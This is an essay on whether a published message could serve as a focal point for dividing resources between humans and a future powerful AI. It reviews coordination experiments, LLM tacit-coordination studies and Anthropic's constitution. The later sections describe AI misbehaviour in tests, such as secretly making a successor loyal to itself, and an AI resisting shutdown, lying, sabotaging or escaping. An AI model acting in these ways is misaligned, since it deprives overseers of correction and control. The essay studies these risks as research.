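Some focal points might be available even to parties with no shared past. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines asking members of every plausible intelligent civilization whether some kind of behaviour is good or bad. They answer separately, and it is common knowledge that each is trying to give the most common answer. If that answer would be "good", the behaviour is Schelling-good. Critch distinguishes this claim about what they would converge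 on from the claim that the behaviour really is good.

Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources across another agent's boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Any civilization needs some of its internal arrangements to remain stable, which readily explains a norm against stealing. A successful civilization with the opposite norm is hard to imagine, because every part of it would have to devote heavy resources to guarding itself against the others. This difference is easy to notice, and everyone is looking for the answer that others will notice, so even a small lead for "bad" should grow as each respondent takes it into account. Critch argues in the same way that mutually beneficial trade is Schelling-good. He also lists some answers about humans and AIs, including that it is good to respect clear resource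 boundaries and bad for one civilization to destroy another.

This is consistent with the symmetry argument. "Stealing is good" and "stealing is bad" are not interchangeable, because a civilization would fare differently depending on which it adopted. One of the answers, like the lever with the 0.9 reward, has a feature that strangers can find for themselves.

The respondents might not find the Schelling answer as easily as Critch expects. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments that he shuts down his coding agents and reclaims their resources all the time, and that a civilization of such agents, all serving one superintelligence, might see nothing wrong with this or never think of stealing as a moral question. Critch replied that the agents may not count as separate from the larger system if it constantly takes over their work, and that in his thought experiment everyone is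 answering the same question. But Dai's civilization resembles one way a powerful AI might be organized, so his objection bears directly on what such an AI would find obvious. Another commenter doubted that any norm of this kind would stop very powerful beings from trampling on much weaker ones. Critch stresses that a civilization could recognize a Schelling answer without following it.

Even if he is right about every answer on his list, the answers are too general to settle terms. Humans and the AI could agree that stealing is bad and still fight over the north-west quarter of the field, because each side believed it was theirs. The AI could work out without a message that stealing is bad and trade is good, so a message would be more useful if it named the boundary, which would let both sides apply the rule they already share.

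Critch also describes a "terrestrial" version of his idea, in which the respondents all come from Earth and can draw on its history. That allows more specific answers, but the answers depend on who the respondents think the others are. Critch expected people meeting in Paris to choose the Eiffel Tower. A reader who had lived in Paris for most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he asked a language model, it chose the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French.

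### Could the AI predict the message?

Hu and colleagues observe that if an agent could accurately predict what people will do, it could coordinate with them by choosing the best response. A superintelligence might be extremely good at predicting people. It might even predict what they would write to it, in which case it is unclear why they should bother writing.

Suppose humans never publish anything about the field, and the AI calculates a 90 per cent chance that they would have named the north–south line if they had. The humans sending out the machines haven't made this calculation and don't know that the AI has. If they pick a line at random, the AI will match them only half the time, however accurate its prediction. The prediction can't fully replace a published text, because a text would also change what humans do and what they expect the AI to do.

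The AI might instead predict the humans' actual choice. If the humans had privately settled on a line and the AI guessed it correctly, the two sides could avoid a fight without any message. But the humans couldn't know in advance that the AI would guess correctly, so they might prepare for a fight or attack first. If they were waiting for a sign of what the AI would do, they might not yet have made a choice for it to predict.

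Suppose that humans do publish a text. The AI could perhaps reconstruct it from other evidence without reading it, but the text would still matter because it would be the reason humans expected the north–south line. The objection shows at most that a sufficiently capable AI need not read the message, though humans would still have to write it.

An AI might also have difficulty reconstructing the message. It could produce thousands of proposals that humans might have written, but which of them became widely known could depend on who posted it, what else was in the news that week, or a coin toss between two drafts. General knowledge of humans would give the AI only probabilities, which might not be enough if a clash would be far worse than holding back. Learning which text humans published would remove that uncertainty, but not the AI's doubts about whether they would act on it.

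The objection is strongest against messages with obvious contents. An AI does not need a letter to learn that humans would like to survive. The more predictable a proposal is, the less the AI learns from it, though humans may also find it easier to expect. A message gives the AI the most new information when it specifies one of several options the AI had considered equally likely.

An AI that has the whole human record might not need a deliberate message. Lerer and Peysakhovich's drivers learned a convention from 20 examples, and the record contains far more examples of conventions about property, borders, promises and queues. Where a settled human practice fits the case, the AI can follow it. But the drivers were joining a group that already had a stable convention. Humans and powerful AIs have no such history together, and human history offers conflicting precedents, from treaties between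 equals to conquest. The record also contains many rival proposals, and a new message could get lost among them, much as people using Schelling's map could fail to meet when they had several crossroads to choose from.

The AI might still find a subtle pattern in all this that pointed to one outcome. But if humans could not see the pattern too, they would not expect the AI to act on it, so it would be useless as a focal point. The two can share only the clues that the less capable side can recognize, and a short public text is a clue that both can read.

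## How a published suggestion changes behaviour, and how conflicting interests weaken it

Schelling imagined a busy junction where the traffic lights have failed. A bystander steps into the road and starts directing traffic. Two drivers approach from different streets, each wanting to go first, and the bystander waves one on and signals to the other to stop. The bystander has no power to punish anyone, but the second driver can see that the first has noticed the signal to go, so he expects that car to keep coming. He stops because a collision would be worse than waiting.

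*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) argues that law works partly in the same way. Economists usually explain obedience to law by the threat of punishment, and sociologists by respect for legitimate authority. McAdams, a legal scholar, accepts both explanations and adds a third. A new rule to drive on the right would change how people drive even if nobody enforced it, because everyone would expect others to follow it. When people don't know how to coordinate, he writes, "it takes surprisingly little to guide expectations and behavior".

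The theory covers disputes as well as traffic. Two neighbours may both want a strip of land along their boundary, and each may prefer losing it to fighting over it. If a legal rule gives the strip to one of them, the other has reason to expect him to insist, and therefore a reason to yield. McAdams and Nadler mention some advantages laws have over other public statements: governments publicize them widely, people tend to regard them as legitimate, and officials may have a reputation for predicting outcomes correctly. A text someone posts online for a future AI starts with none of these advantages.

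### Following a coin toss

In the hawk/dove game, letting a coin toss decide who insists raises each player's average payoff from 0.5 to 1. Game theorists call this correlated play, because the coin toss ties the two choices together. But the players share this benefit only until they know whom the coin will favour.

Once the coin has landed, the player who has to yield gets 0 if both obey, which is less than the 0.5 he could have expected without a coin. As McAdams and Nadler point out, he may expect the winner to insist, which is a reason to yield, but the winner may expect him to ignore a result he dislikes. We can't tell from theory alone whether people will follow such a signal.

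The conflict is milder in a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Suppose each gets 3 at their own preferred place, 1 at the other's, and nothing if they end up apart. The formulas in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of research on how people reason in games, imply that at the mixed equilibrium each would go to their own favourite place three-quarters of the time. They would meet on only 37.5 per cent of evenings and average 0.75 each. If they let a coin toss choose the place instead, even the loser would get 1.

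Both players should therefore welcome a public signal in Battle of the Sexes, whichever of them it favours. That isn't true of hawk/dove, where a powerful AI might prefer humans to publish nothing rather than a suggestion that it yield.

### The spinner experiment

McAdams and Nadler tested the theory on 103 undergraduates. Eight served as leaders, and the other 95 played about nine rounds of hawk/dove, each against a new, anonymous opponent. The payoffs matched the original hawk/dove table, in dollars.

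Some of the students played without a suggestion. For others, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round, and it pointed to one of the two equilibria. In the remaining two conditions, a student leader wrote a suggestion on the blackboard. The experimenters chose the leaders either by drawing tickets or by giving everyone a quiz about a recent election and picking the top scorers. They secretly told the leaders what to write, following the same random order as the spinner, and paid them according to how many pairs complied. In the instructions, the experimenters told players that they were free to ignore the suggestion.

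| Source of the suggestion | Choices that matched it | Pairs reaching the suggested outcome | Pairs in which both insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 26% | 25% |
| Spinner | 65% | 42% | 23% |
| Leader chosen at random | 74% | 55% | 19% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% | 58% | 18% |

McAdams and Nadler measured only the first column of figures. For students who received no suggestion, a match means doing what the others were told to do in the same round. The last two columns are calculated from the first, assuming that the two players chose independently and followed advice to insist as often as advice to yield. Players were about 14 percentage points less likely to do what was suggested when the suggestion was to insist, so fights were probably rarer than the table implies and mutual yielding more common.

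The spinner alone had an effect more than half as large as the largest one, although everyone could see that it was random and had no authority. Leaders chosen by quiz had a larger effect than the spinner, and the difference was statistically significant. The effect of randomly chosen leaders didn't differ significantly from that of the spinner or the quiz-chosen leaders. The effect didn't steadily grow or fade over the nine rounds.

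The students also came to see the suggestions as fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the fairness of opponents who had followed the suggestion at 5.3 on average, and of those who had not at 4.5. They gave the lowest ratings to opponents who insisted when the suggestion was to yield. McAdams and Nadler speculate that the students realized that, before the spin, everyone can expect to gain from a practice of obeying it. If they are right, people might come to see a message's terms as fair partly because the terms were already public.

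The experiment couldn't show why the suggestions worked. Players may have reasoned that their opponents would follow the spinner. Or the spinner may simply have brought one option to mind, much as a random number on a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates of unrelated quantities in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. McAdams and Nadler think the first explanation is more likely. An AI might not be susceptible to the second kind of influence, but if it knew that humans were, it would still have a reason to consider a public suggestion when predicting what they would do.

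### A stolen cat and an unfinished contract

A spinner is very different from a law, so McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, asked people to imagine a legal dispute. In the scenario, the participant has adopted a kitten, a thief takes it, and a stranger called Morgan buys it at a farmers' market without knowing it was stolen. A third person is looking after the cat. The participant and Morgan must each write down whether they insist on having the cat or give in, without knowing what the other has written.

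In the hawk/dove version, if both claimants insist, the cat goes to a distant shelter and may die, which the experimenters valued at a loss of $200 for each claimant. In a second version, if both insist, the cat goes to a responsible owner far away, which is worth $50 to each claimant, while giving in to someone who insists is worth nothing. This makes the dispute a prisoner's dilemma, in which insisting is best for each claimant whatever the other does. Some participants read that the law gave the cat to Morgan, and others read that no court had ever decided such a case. All of them read that the police and the courts would do nothing.

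Among the 361 people included in the analysis, the law made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where 66 per cent insisted without it and 64 per cent with it. In the hawk/dove version, the share who insisted fell from 44 to 27 per cent. The theory predicts this pattern, since a suggestion should matter only when a game has more than one equilibrium. The fall in the hawk/dove version was statistically significant, but the law's effect was not significantly larger there than in the prisoner's dilemma, which weakens the evidence for the theory.

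The second experiment gave clearer results. In it, 92 law students imagined negotiating a contract that was settled except for the compensation due if either side broke it. Each side preferred a different compensation clause. In one version, both would rather accept the other's clause than have no contract, as in Battle of the Sexes. Telling the students that the law's default was the clause the other side wanted cut the share who held out for their own from 72 to 42 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where both sides would rather have no contract than accept the other's clause, the share fell only from 90 to 78 per cent. This time the difference between the two games was significant, though the dispute was hypothetical and the students had no money at stake.

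In the cat experiment, the 97 people who said they had chosen what they thought was deserved appear to have ignored the law entirely, even when the cat might die. Humans would also read a message written to an AI, and those who believe that the Earth is rightfully theirs might likewise ignore terms that gave part of it away.

### One dollar in a hundred

McAdams and Nadler did not expect a very small conflict of interest to matter. They imagined two people trying to name the same whole number. The first would receive $100 for a match on an odd number and $99 for a match on an even one, while the second would receive $99 for odd and $100 for even. Most people think of the number one, and McAdams and Nadler assumed that the second player would choose it and accept $99 rather than risk getting nothing. They saw no reason in principle why the effect should vanish even if the second player got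 only $10.

In the same year, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich showed in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that one dollar could make a large difference. They asked people in Chicago to imagine choosing between the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street, while a University of Chicago student made the same choice. The two would be paid only if their choices matched. When each would get $100 at either building, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two people picked at random from such a group would match 82 per cent of the time.

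The researchers then changed the payoffs so that one player would get $100 at the Sears Tower and $101 at the AT&T Building, and the other would get the reverse. Only 60 per cent of 99 people now chose the Sears Tower. *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* (Crawford, 2008) reports that when the difference was $10, 50 per cent of those who would do better at the AT&T Building and 47 per cent of those who would do better at the Sears Tower chose the Sears Tower. At those rates, players would match half the time, as often as if they had tossed coins.

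These choices were hypothetical, so the researchers repeated the test for real money, with options labelled X and Y. X was the more prominent label. In the unequal games, player 1 earned more if both chose Y, and player 2 earned more if both chose X.

| What each player gets at the better and the worse match | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
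| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, players did worse than if they had all tossed coins, because most chose the option their partner preferred. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose their own favourite and again failed to coordinate.

The money itself can't explain this. In the ten-cent game, player 1 should choose X if he thinks player 2 is more than about 50.5 per cent likely to do so, which is barely above the threshold in the equal game. The extra ten cents must have changed what players expected of each other.

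### Reasoning in steps and reasoning as a team

Crawford and colleagues explain the results with "level-k" thinking. In this theory, people start by guessing what someone would do on instinct. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to that instinctive choice, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Few people go beyond two or three steps. In another set of experiments that Crawford describes, 88 people each played 16 guessing games, and 43 of them matched one type of reasoner's answers exactly in at least seven games. Of these 43, 20 were at level 1, 12 were at level 2, and only eight gave the answers that standard equilibrium theory predicts.

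For the X and Y games, the researchers assumed that an instinctive player leans slightly towards whatever pays him more. Suppose player 1 thinks that an instinctive player 2 will choose X 52 per cent of the time. In the ten-cent game, X earns player 1 an average of $2.60 (52 per cent of $5) and Y earns him $2.45 (48 per cent of $5.10), so he chooses X. When the difference is a dollar, Y earns him $2.88 (48 per cent of $6), so he chooses Y. A level-1 player 2 who reasons the same way chooses Y in the ten-cent game and X in the dollar game, so the two fail to coordinate in both games.

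A level-2 player foresees what a level-1 partner will do and matches it. If 70 per cent of people are at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, 70 per cent of player 1s and 30 per cent of player 2s should choose X in the ten-cent game. The actual figures were 78 and 28 per cent. The theory is less accurate for the equal game, where it predicts that everybody will choose X, but only 76 per cent did. It accounts for the reversal only if the instinctive player chooses the option that pays him more between 50.5 and 54.5 per cent of the time, a narrow range that nobody had predicted beforehand.

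"Team reasoning" is a different account of how people coordinate, in which each player asks which rule would be best for both if both followed it, rather than what the other player will do. Two team reasoners would both go to the Sears Tower, because they would see that only its fame can bring them together and that a dollar is trivial compared with the risk of missing each other. This account fits the results when payoffs are equal, but it can't explain why coordination collapsed when they differed by one dollar.

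*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that these experiments and a related set by Bardsley and colleagues each contained some evidence of both kinds of thinking. The survey adds that team reasoning may be less useful when a lot is at stake, because once payoffs differ substantially, there is rarely one rule that is best for each player if everyone follows it. If humans and an AI disagreed about who should get a tenth of all resources, team reasoning would give them no obvious answer.

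In level-k models, the cleverer player doesn't necessarily get more. In a Battle of the Sexes game without labels, a level-1 player expects his partner to choose at random, so he chooses his own favourite. A level-2 player expects this and chooses his partner's favourite, because matching on his second choice is better than not matching.

Crawford presents level-k as a theory of how people behave in situations that are new to them. The first serious dispute between humans and a powerful AI would be such a situation, and early choices can have lasting effects. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio in which groups of seven people repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 14, and each person's payoff depended on their own choice and the group's median. If the median starts between 4 and 7, the payoffs give each player a reason to choose lower, and the group drifts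 towards 3, where everyone earns 60. If it starts at 8, the group drifts up towards 12, where everyone earns 112. Groups almost always ended up at the equilibrium their first choices pointed towards. A suggestion that raised the first median from 7 to 8 would therefore nearly double what everyone earned in the end, even if they had forgotten the suggestion by then.

### Larger stakes and clearer suggestions

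Later experiments have mostly confirmed that labels are less effective when interests conflict. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that people coordinated better with more money at stake when their payoffs were equal, but not when the payoffs differed. The high stakes in a conflict with an AI would therefore not, by themselves, make either side more likely to settle on a prominent option that favoured the other.

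Penczynski and colleagues (2021) split up the payoffs in Battle of the Sexes to draw attention to the players' common interest. Coordination improved when this common interest was very prominent, but conflict still reduced coordination. Isoni and colleagues (2013) studied bargaining games in which two people silently claim objects on a shared table. The layout of the table still helped them divide the objects when some divisions favoured one player, but it helped less than when their interests matched.

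These findings seem hard to reconcile with the spinner's success in hawk/dove, where the winner got $2 and the loser nothing. Part of the explanation is that McAdams and Nadler counted individual choices, while Crawford and colleagues calculated how often pairs would match. If 65 per cent of players follow a spinner, about 54.5 per cent of pairs will reach an equilibrium, either because both players followed it or because neither did. With leaders chosen by quiz, the figure would be about 64 per cent. Both rates are higher than the 50 per cent expected with no suggestion and the 46 to 52 per cent in most of the unequal games run by Crawford and colleagues, but they are far from reliable coordination.

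The suggestions were also clearer. The spinner indicated an action for each player, while nobody in the other experiments said that both should choose X. Players had to notice that X was more prominent and then guess whether their partner would treat this as a clue. Explicit advice has worked elsewhere despite conflict. McAdams and Nadler cite experiments by Schotter and Sopher in which people who had just played Battle of the Sexes sent advice to their successors. The advice strongly influenced the successors, even though they received it in private and knew almost as much as the advisers.

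The spinner also chose at random which student should yield, so a student who was told to yield in one round might be told to insist in the next, whereas X always favoured the same player. Ignoring the suggestion was riskier in hawk/dove, because a player who insisted against advice could lose a dollar, while players who mismatched on X and Y only missed the payment.

Neither group varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell from their results which mattered most. The results give some reason to think that a message should state what each side should do, rather than rely on one option to stand out. It might also help if the message covered many disputes and decided some in the AI's favour.

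### When the speaker is one of the players

Unlike a spinner, humans would have a stake in the outcome they suggested, because their message would address them as well as AI. McAdams and Nadler warn that when players in games like these talk to each other, each may merely insist on the outcome he prefers.

Players who prefer different outcomes can still coordinate if only one of them can speak. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, let players announce what they intended to do before they chose. Without announcements, pairs coordinated less than half the time. When only one player could make an announcement, they coordinated about 95 per cent of the time, nearly always on the outcome that player preferred. When both made announcements at once, the rate was only a little above half, because they often named different outcomes. Several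 rounds of announcements helped somewhat.

A powerful AI can't reply to a text written before it exists, but once it can read the text, it could also publish its own proposal. There would then be two announcements before anybody had to act, unlike in the case with one speaker. Humans would keep the advantage of speaking first only if both sides already treated the human text as settled by the time the AI answered.

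The success of a single speaker may also depend on the game. In Battle of the Sexes, someone who is going to the Sears Tower has no reason to send her partner to the AT&T Building, so he can believe what she tells him. In hawk/dove, a speaker can have a reason to mislead. Suppose humans announce that they will insist. If the AI believes them, it should yield, and they then do best to insist. But humans who planned to yield would also want the AI to believe this announcement, since they would get 1 if it yielded and 0 if it insisted. The AI therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the humans plan to insist or yield.

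In a simple hawk/dove game, the AI could more easily believe a message saying that humans will yield than one demanding that the AI yield. If humans said they would yield but planned to insist, an AI that believed them would insist too, and the result would be a fight. A demand might still coordinate the two sides as the spinner did, since the spinner also revealed nothing about anyone's intentions. But the AI would have to expect humans to act on a demand that they had every reason to make whether or not they meant it.

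The way humans adopt a message might make it more informative. McAdams and Nadler discuss an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which groups of three decided whether to contribute to a common fund. Under one rule, anyone who held back faced a deduction too small to make contributing worthwhile. When the groups had voted for the rule themselves, they contributed three times as much as when the experimenters imposed it or when there was no rule. McAdams and Nadler suggest that group members took a vote for the rule as a sign that the voter meant to contribute. An AI could learn more about human intentions from terms that many people had visibly endorsed than from one author's letter.

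If the two sides' interests are completely opposed, the listener should ignore whatever the speaker says, and trying to interpret it can make things worse. In an example Crawford takes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Cao Cao is fleeing and must choose between two roads. His enemy Kongming waits on one of them and lights campfires there. Cao Cao has read that armies make a show of force where they are weak, so he takes the road with the fires and runs into the ambush. The signal was truthful, but he misread it because he assumed an enemy would lie. An AI that regarded humans as enemies might misread a sincere proposal for the same reason.

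All the players in these experiments were human, although researchers have since run coordination games with language models. The players also had roughly equal standing. They were mostly students, they knew the same payoffs, and neither side could change the game or overpower the other. Some evidence suggests that people behave differently once they believe they have earned a higher position. McAdams and Nadler cite an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues (1994) in which one person decided how to divide a sum of money with another, who had no say. Twenty per cent of the deciders kept everything when the experimenters assigned the role at random, compared with 40 per cent when the role went to those who had scored best in a quiz.

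## Whether humans and an AI would both expect the message to be followed

The students who followed the spinner were playing against other students. For a message to coordinate humans and an AI, each has to expect the other to act on it.

### What stands out to language models

Today's language models offer some evidence on whether an AI and a person would notice the same things, although a future AI may work quite differently. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Under the instruction "pick", respondents simply chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to guess a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", partners earned points only if they chose the same option.

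The researchers measured agreement with a coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly drawn respondents gave the same answer. They multiplied this by the number of options, so with five options, random choice would produce a score of 1 and full agreement a score of 5. If 40 of 50 people chose "Saturday night" and 10 chose "Monday morning", the score would be about 3.4.

The main tests used three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two open models from OpenAI (GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B). Aharon and colleagues also ran smaller Llama and Qwen models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives average scores for people and for the larger models in two of the families.

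| | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family coordinated with each other about as well as people did, or better. When the researchers pooled all seven main models, the models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

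People rarely agreed unless they were trying to, whereas the models often agreed when simply picking an answer, and trying to match added little. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from their similarity to one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 16 models: the goal affected how often answers matched, but most of the agreement was present without it. Separate runs of the same model agreed 58 per cent of the time when simply picking and 72 per cent when told to match, compared with 14 and 31 per cent for people. Even when the experimenters rewarded different answers, the models' answers matched 27 per cent of the time.

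A model can reasonably assume that a copy of itself will reason as it does. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) distinguishes theories of coordination that rely on this assumption from methods such as other-play, which are meant for agents that can't make it. Humans and an AI also can't assume that the other will reason as they do.

People and models answered the Nottingham questions differently. Given five times of the week, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

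More reasoning didn't help. When Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss-120B reason for longer, it often produced an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a list they had shuffled.

A prompt about culture did help. It told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, and that it should choose with that in mind. Scores rose to the human level or above, and the models now chose Saturday night almost every time. But the prompt could also make a model rely too much on local history. GPT-oss-120B sometimes chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest's football team won the league.

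The original prompt had told the models that their partner was another language model, so a model that chose 1979 had not necessarily misjudged people. The scores also measure how well models agree with each other, and models can agree on an answer people wouldn't give. In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, and the culture prompt didn't help the models. When prompted to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their score was then 2.86, close to the human score of 2.88, but a person who chose Florida would not have matched a model that chose Ontario.

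Aharon and colleagues came closer to testing humans and models together when they mixed people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's. On the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, the mixed group scored 1.31, compared with 2.18 for people alone. If half the answers in the mixture came from the model, about a quarter of random pairs would contain two human answers, a quarter two model answers, and half one of each. A score of 1.31 would then mean that the human-model pairs matched at most slightly more often than they would by chance. The culture prompt reduced the loss from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham, and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam.

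*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) similarly reports that people learn to form conventions with other people, and language models with other language models, but that people and language models do not learn to form them with each other.

These failures make a written message look more useful, because it states the outcome. The AI doesn't have to work out whether people would think of Florida or Ontario, but it still has to judge whether they will follow the message.

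### When the model and the person want different things

Aharon and colleagues also tested the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players sit at different squares of a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without talking, each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. One obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player.

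The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B's choices with those that students had made in an earlier study. Pairs of students earned a total of 51.5 points across the games, while student-model pairs earned about 61, whichever side the model played. The model behaved most like a program that followed the nearest-player rule. The smaller GPT-oss-20B was a much worse partner, and extra reasoning again made no difference.

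The model could have earned more by claiming every disc. It earned 29.1 points when it played first, while a program that claimed every disc in the same position earned 37.5 and left the students with a loss of 11.1. That result depends on the students' choices being fixed in advance. If they had known they were facing a program that would claim everything, they could have given up the discs to avoid the penalties, or claimed them out of spite.

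GPT-4, an older model, did worse in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which it chose its own favourite in every round, whereas people usually learn to take turns. Prompting the model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method called social chain-of-thought, significantly improved coordination. GPT-4 may already have been able to form the right expectation but not used it when choosing its move.

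### How a text reaches a model

A model can encounter a text in its training data, usually as one document among billions, or a developer can deliberately train the model on it. The model can also read the text while working, if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it online.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its training data. They trained four models from scratch, varying only that text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was "misaligned", meaning contrary to what its developers intended. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

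The researchers had written documents in which AIs faced situations like those in some of the scenarios. They held out the other scenarios to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
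| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples also lasted through later training. All four models were trained in the same way to become assistants, then tested with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The bad examples had a less consistent effect. After the later training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because later training can more easily correct behaviour that the earlier text clearly described.

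This gives the author of a single letter little reason for optimism. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text, with an average of around 2,800 about good behaviour for each scenario, or some 7.5 million in all. They also described AIs acting well and explained why those AIs had rejected the alternative, whereas a letter to an AI is a request. A closer equivalent would be a large body of stories, articles and textbooks in which humans and AIs settle on the terms of a particular message.

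A developer could produce that much text. Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only near the end of training, using about a tenth as much material. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the largest models in use. They also tested the models on two-option questions and used none of the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. Nobody has shown that the effect would occur in a system capable of fighting humans for resources.

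### Trained habits and expectations

An AI trained on millions of such documents might always choose the terms of a certain message out of habit, whatever it expected humans to do. An AI that treated the message as a focal point would choose those terms because it expected humans to choose them too, and it would stop if it no longer expected that.

As long as humans keep to the terms, nobody can tell these cases apart by observing behavior. Researchers could distinguish them by giving a model the same text and telling it either that every major government has adopted the terms or that nobody in power has heard of them. If the model makes the same choice both times, it is probably acting from habit. The "pick" and "coordinate" instructions are already a crude version of this test, and the results suggest that habit accounts for most of the agreement among current models.

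Habit could still be useful. If humans knew that an AI would keep to the terms regardless, they would have good reason to do the same, and each side's expectations would be correct. But a developer who could reliably instil this habit could perhaps instil a habit of not fighting humans at all. A focal point is more valuable when training has partly failed, and the AI wants things its developers didn't intend but can still be influenced by what it expects humans to do.

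### What Anthropic and Claude owe each other

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the best-known text a company has written for its own AI. It sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude, which is also the main intended reader. According to Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude*, the text is part of Claude's training data, and models also use it to generate more training material, such as simulated conversations.

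The constitution asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, which includes not resisting when Anthropic decides to retrain it or shut it down. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in things it finds abhorrent, but it may not lie, sabotage or escape. The request no longer applies if, for example, someone steals the model. Anthropic explains its reasons at length, but it wants Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake and to comply even if it comes to disagree with those reasons. Anthropic is therefore trying to instill a disposition rather than create a focal point.

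In return, Anthropic says it will explain its reasoning to Claude, tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation, ask for its views on major decisions that might affect it, and aim to give it more autonomy as trust grows. Many of these promises are only to try, seek or aim to do something, so an AI would have trouble telling whether Anthropic had kept most of them. A few are more definite. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the trained parameters) of every model it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. It has also committed to interviewing models about their preferences when it retires them.

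The constitution is openly unfinished on the larger terms. It describes a future in which people treat AI systems with appropriate care, but adds, "We cannot promise this future to Claude." It also raises the question of what Claude and Anthropic owe each other, which Anthropic says it can't yet answer definitively.

The constitution has two advantages over the letters to future AIs. The AI certainly encounters it, and Anthropic, which wrote it, controls whether the AI keeps running. But the constitution leaves its most important terms open, and Anthropic can rewrite it. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that the United States Constitution gets its power from people's respect for it, their willingness to put it above other concerns, and the difficulty of amending it. He thinks it is obviously too early to make Anthropic's document hard to amend, because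 it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. Even if he is right, an AI has less reason to rely on terms that the other side expects to revise.

Anthropic sometimes tests Claude in artificial scenarios, because testing the same behaviour for real would be dangerous or impossible. It hopes to find ways to help Claude trust it "when it counts". An AI that had been through many such tests might mistake a genuine message it read while working, such as an offer from a government, for another test. A text that had been public for years would be harder to mistake for a test, since the AI could find other people's discussions of it.

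### Conventions among many AIs

There may be many powerful AIs, and they might settle on an arrangement among themselves. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how this could happen. They created groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model, and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds and wasn't told it belonged to a group.

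Every group ended up using a single letter. With three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter. These conventions formed because each agent tended to repeat a letter that had just worked and to switch after a failure, even though no agent was trying to create a convention for the group.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In one test with Llama 3.1, agents choosing between Q and M started out evenly split, but by the third round their reactions to past successes and failures had begun to favour M, and groups then tended to settle on it. Testing a message on one copy of a model might therefore reveal little about what a thousand interacting copies would settle on.

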